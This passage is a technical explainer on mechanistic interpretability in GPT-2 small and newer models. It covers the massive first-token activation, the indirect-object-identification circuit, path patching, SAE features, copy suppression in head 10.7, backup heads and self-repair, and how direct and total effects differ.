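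None of these studies shows whether the attention layer or the MLP in block 11 cancels the signal. Reading dimension 447 of each one's output at the first token would answer this in a single run.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, did identify the components in several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early components write the signal, and one or a few late ones write values of similar size and opposite sign. With blocks numbered from 0, their results for six of the models are:

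| Model | Number of blocks | Written by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP 1 | MLP 30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP 3 | MLP 38, attention 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs 3 and 4 | MLP 26, attention 27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 4 | MLPs 44, 45 and 46, attention 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 6 | MLPs 34 and 35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 6 | Attention 39 |

An MLP writes the signal in all six models, as in GPT-2 small. The components that cancel it vary much more. The last block's attention layer is involved in four of the models, and in Qwen3 14B it cancels the signal alone, so one can't assume that GPT-2 small's last MLP removes the signal. The researchers' explanation for such large outputs also doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2, because it relies on the gate in the newer models' MLPs, which GPT-2's MLPs don't have.

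Further tests are also needed to show whether block 11 erases the signal in the strict sense, by reading the earlier write and cancelling it. Block 11 applies the same weights at every position but doesn't subtract 3,000 everywhere, so it must respond to something specific to the first token. The obvious candidate is the massive signal itself.

If block 11 reads the signal, normalisation hides the signal's size. Dimension 447 is close to 27.7 after normalisation whether its raw value is 3,000 or 2,000, so block 11 should write about −3,000 in both cases. The cancellation would then work only because the signal is nearly the same size in every text. To test this, one could lower dimension 447 from 3,000 to 2,000 just before block 11 and see whether the dimension is near −1,000 after the block.

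## Do the attributions agree with a circuit already known in GPT-2 small?

The signal at the first token is unusually large, so a better check on these methods is an ordinary behaviour whose mechanism researchers have already traced by intervention. The best-studied one in GPT-2 small is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

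Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates of this kind with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such prompts. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". But the indirect object's average probability was only 49 per cent, so about half the probability went to tokens other than the two names.

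### The circuit by block

Wang and colleagues traced the preference to 26 attention heads in seven groups. The last column of the table gives the logit difference when the circuit runs without one group. They applied mean ablation to the removed heads and to all heads outside the circuit. The intact circuit has a difference of 2.62 in this list. (The main text implies about 3.1, so the levels are approximate.)

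| Blocks | Heads | Writes at | Role | Logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated | 0.60 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token | 1.31 |
| 5 and 6 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and mark the name as repeated (induction) | 0.97 |
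| 7 and 8 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from the first | 0.24 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output (name movers) | 2.11 |
| 10 and 11 | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and write against it (negative heads) | 4.07 |
| 9 to 11 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing (backup heads) | Discussed below |

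The heads in blocks 7 and 8 pass on two signals, the repeated name itself and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from altered prompts, for example with the two names swapped in the first clause. The results fit a simple formula, with an average error of 7 per cent of the original difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

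Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. Position matters more than the name. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model predicted "John" over "Mary" about as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

The circuit also implies that adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should make the model fail more often, because it would interfere with the heads that detect the repeated name. On such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the subject above the correct name 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

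### How path patching found the heads

Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on a head. It can't separate what head 9.9 writes for the output from what it causes through heads in blocks 10 and 11. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure one route at a time. It needs a second prompt with unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". To test the route from head 9.9 to the output:

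1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, using head 9.9's output from the second prompt and holding every other head at its original output.
3. Compute the logits from the resulting final stream vector and see how far the logit difference has moved.

The route can also end at a later head's query, the vector that the head compares with earlier tokens to set its attention. In that case, one saves the altered query in step 2, inserts it into a new run of the original prompt and lets everything after it run normally.

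Only a few heads, all in the last blocks, had a large direct effect on the output. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then worked backwards. They traced the name movers' queries to heads in blocks 7 and 8, and traced what those heads copy to the heads that detect repetition.

"Direct" has a slightly broader meaning here than in direct logit attribution. Step 2 holds the other heads fixed but lets the MLPs and the normalisation change, so the measurement includes the effect of head 9.9's output through later MLPs. The two methods agree for the name movers. The more these heads attend to a name, the more they write along that name's column of the output matrix, with a correlation above 0.81.

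Splitting the logits by source would therefore identify the blocks that write the answer, but it would attribute little to blocks 7 and 8. Four heads in those blocks write the signal that determines which name block 9 copies, and without them the circuit loses almost all of its preference for the correct name.

The circuit is an imperfect standard for judging other methods. It contains no MLPs, yet removing block 0's MLP reversed the model's preference. Removing any other single MLP did little, but removing all 11 together gave a logit difference of −1.1. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, so the circuit must be missing some heads or interactions that the model can use.

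### What SAE features add to the heads

Attention SAE features mostly support this account. Kissane and colleagues had already found the same roles for heads 3.0, 4.11, 5.5 and 6.9 on general web text.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding text before the whole sentence made no difference. To explain the signal, Kissane and colleagues set the features of block 5's attention output to zero one at a time, and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to fire on a repeated name according to whether it had first appeared before or after "and".

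They tested this without SAEs, replacing the attention outputs of blocks 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. One alteration changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of "John", but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference, on a scale where 0 means setting those outputs to zero. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent. Distance is therefore a poor explanation. The 43 per cent that was preserved suggests that the signal doesn't depend entirely on the word "and", although "alongside" may partly have the same effect.

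The head and feature accounts agree that blocks 5 and 6 write this signal. Path patching found the heads and which tokens they move information between, while the features suggested what that information was.

Kearney's measurements of how well single MLP neurons detect repeated tokens agree less well with the circuit. If his 12-layer results are for GPT-2 small, block 5's attention writes the repeated-token property, as the circuit requires. But the largest rise in accuracy came after attention in block 1, where the circuit has no heads. Other heads may write the same property without contributing to this task.

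The evidence on block 0 is more consistent. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that subtracting the original token embedding from the stream just after block 0 slightly lowered GPT-2 small's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later blocks apparently read the token's identity mainly from what block 0's MLP writes. This helps explain why removing that MLP damages the model and why feature directions change so much across block 0.

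### An audit of failures at layer 8

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) asked whether SAE features reveal why the model fails at this task. They ran 300 prompts through GPT-2 small and Bloom's layer-8 SAE, averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens, and compared the averages between failures and successes. The model succeeded on 79.7 per cent of the prompts.

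This figure isn't comparable with the 99.3 per cent above, although the paper treats it as consistent with the earlier work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the model's first word was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues required only that the model give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

Of the 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest difference was in feature 8/17491, which Neuronpedia labels as concerning cryptographic keys. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It was almost inactive unless the object being given was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same split as for the "keys" prompts, so it seems to detect the word whether or not the model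 fails.

Three checks counted against the feature as the cause:

- Subtracting it from the stream at every token moved accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, a change of one prompt in the wrong direction.
- A simple classifier predicted failure equally well from the raw 768 numbers and from the 100 strongest features. Its score was 0.93 in both cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
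- In five runs with different random prompts, "the keys" always produced failure rates of at least 75 per cent, but 8/17491 was the strongest feature in only one.

The last result suggests that several features carry the information about "keys", so removing one may not be enough. The relevant effect could also have occurred before block 8. Or the naming circuit may work normally on these prompts. "Gave the keys to" can continue with "the", as in "the keys to the house", and the scoring would count that as a failure even if "Mary" still had a higher logit than "John". Measuring the logit difference between the two names on the same prompts would show whether this happened.

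The audit provides little evidence about the name movers in any case. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose layer 8 partly because they expected the candidate answer to be in the stream by then, but the layer-8 SAE reads the stream before block 8. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 have run at that point, while 8.6, 8.10 and every name mover have not. The researchers found that one feature connected with giving and offering fired more strongly on successes and took this as slight support for the name-mover account, but the feature can't reflect anything a name mover wrote.

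### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Two heads in the circuit work against the right answer, which looks odd until one examines them on other text. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 mainly prevents the model from repeating words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Then:

1. The prediction of "love" is present in the stream at "and", where head 10.7 computes its query.
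2. The head attends back to the earlier "love", because the query matches that token.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", leaving more probability for "war".

On the naming task, the same mechanism makes "Mary" less likely, because "Mary" is both strongly predicted and already in the text. The suppression isn't strong enough to change the model's top prediction.

McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to check the second and third steps. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, a token is among the ten the head suppresses most when the head attends only to it. If the query contains only the prediction of one token, the head's best match is that token in 95.7 per cent of cases.

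They then tested how much of the head's behaviour on web text this mechanism explains. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They kept even this only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the stream already predicted most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. The measure was

share explained = 1 − D(all but copy suppression removed) / D(head's whole direct effect removed)

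where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predictions move from the original ones. The result was 76.9 per cent.

The number depends on the measure, and counting absolute changes in the loss instead gives only 45 per cent. The same test also gives more than 50 per cent for many other heads in the last three blocks, including heads not known for suppression, so 76.9 per cent is less distinctive than it seems. The weights and the examples are stronger evidence. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head improved most, and 80 per cent of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression.

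### Does suppression count as removal?

If the feature is the prediction "the next word is Mary", head 10.7 removes part of it. The name movers add to the stream along the output column for "Mary", and head 10.7 then subtracts along the same column. Head 10.7 also responds to the earlier write, which is the main requirement for erasure. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, both negative heads reduced the prediction of "Mary" by less, and head 10.7 even began to increase it.

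But this erasure differs from the one in GELU-4L, where six heads copied an earlier head's output with its sign reversed. The prediction determines where head 10.7 attends, and the head then subtracts from the prediction of the token there. The amount it subtracts therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the prediction. Suppose the attention is split evenly between "Mary" and everything else. If a stronger prediction raises the attention score for "Mary" by 1, the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.73, and it can't exceed 1 however high the score rises.

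The head also leaves intact the information used to make the prediction. "Mary" remains in the residual stream at its own position, where head 11.10 can still attend to it. Saying that the head "removed the feature" would therefore greatly overstate its effect, and "lowered a prediction" is more accurate.

Many newer models have a broader kind of reversal that GPT-2 seems to lack. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write partly against the one before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. An average over whole layers can hide the effect of a single head like 10.7, so the two findings are compatible. A feature found at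 one layer may be more likely to disappear in the next layer in Llama 3 than in GPT-2 small.

### Why ablation can understate a writer

Judged by ablation alone, the name movers look like the least important of the groups that support the right answer. Removing all three from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent. To find out why, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching after the removal. Other heads in blocks 9 to 11 now wrote the answer, and they named eight of them backup name movers. The circuit's logit difference fell as follows when they removed more and more heads:

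| Heads removed so far | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| Also 10.0 | 1.91 |
| Also 9.6 | 2.11 |
| Also 10.10 and 10.6 | 1.65 |
| Also 10.2 and 10.1 | 1.37 |
| Also 11.2 | 0.95 |
| Also 9.7 | 0.81 |

The three name movers account for a drop of 0.51, and the next six heads for 1.30. Removing head 9.6 raised the difference, although its direct effect on the answer is strongly positive. A normal run also isn't enough to identify all the backup heads, because only four of the eight behave much like name movers in it, and head 11.2 normally favours the subject.

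McDougall and colleagues found two mechanisms behind the compensation. The negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have predicted it. Without that prediction they suppress "Mary" less, and this accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation. The backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the copying stops, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

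For most backup heads, this response hardly depends on the output column for "Mary". When the researchers left the name movers' effect along that column intact and changed only the rest, the backup heads still compensated. So the name movers must write something else that the backup heads read, and direct logit attribution would miss it.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. Removing 10.7 raises the circuit's logit difference by 0.65 with 11.10 present, but by 0.94 without it. Ablating 10.7 alone therefore shows only about 70 per cent of the effect it has when 11.10 can't compensate.

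### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely token, as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small.

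Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads on ordinary text, in models that included GPT-2 small and several sizes of Pythia. They define self-repair by comparing two changes in the logit of the correct token:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text reduces that contribution to about 0. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

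Many heads in later layers had positive self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after a head was removed. A fixed correction, such as assuming that later layers restore 70 per cent, would therefore not work.

Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation, the same step that makes direct logit attribution inexact, rather than from another head or MLP. Removing a head often shortens the final stream vector, which makes the divisor smaller. If the divisor shrinks by 2 per cent, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which offsets more than half of the loss from removing a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. The change in the divisor also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M,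 the divisor shrank on 91 per cent of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

MLPs that erase earlier writes also cause self-repair, because they have less to erase once the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda found that a small set of neurons produces most of this effect, and that the set varies by prompt.

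### Measuring direct and total effects separately

The remedy is to report both effects. The direct effect measures what a component wrote, so it is the better guide to which layer wrote a feature. The total effect, measured by ablating the component and letting later layers respond, shows how much the result depends on that component. The name movers have a large direct effect and a small total effect, while the heads in blocks 7 and 8 have small direct effects on the output and a very large total effect.

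If an ablation has a much smaller effect than the direct effect predicts, one can remeasure the direct effects of all later components after the ablation, as Wang and colleagues did, and then remove the components whose direct effects have grown. To find how much of the gap comes from the normalisation, one can hold later heads and MLPs at their original outputs while letting the normalisation respond.

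The same comparison works for an SAE feature, with its pre-activation in place of the logit. In the earlier example, blocks 4 and 5 together added to block 3's direct contribution of 4.0. If they had instead compensated for its removal, ablating block 3 could have lowered the pre-activation by only 1.0, and the ablation alone would have made block 3 look like a minor source.
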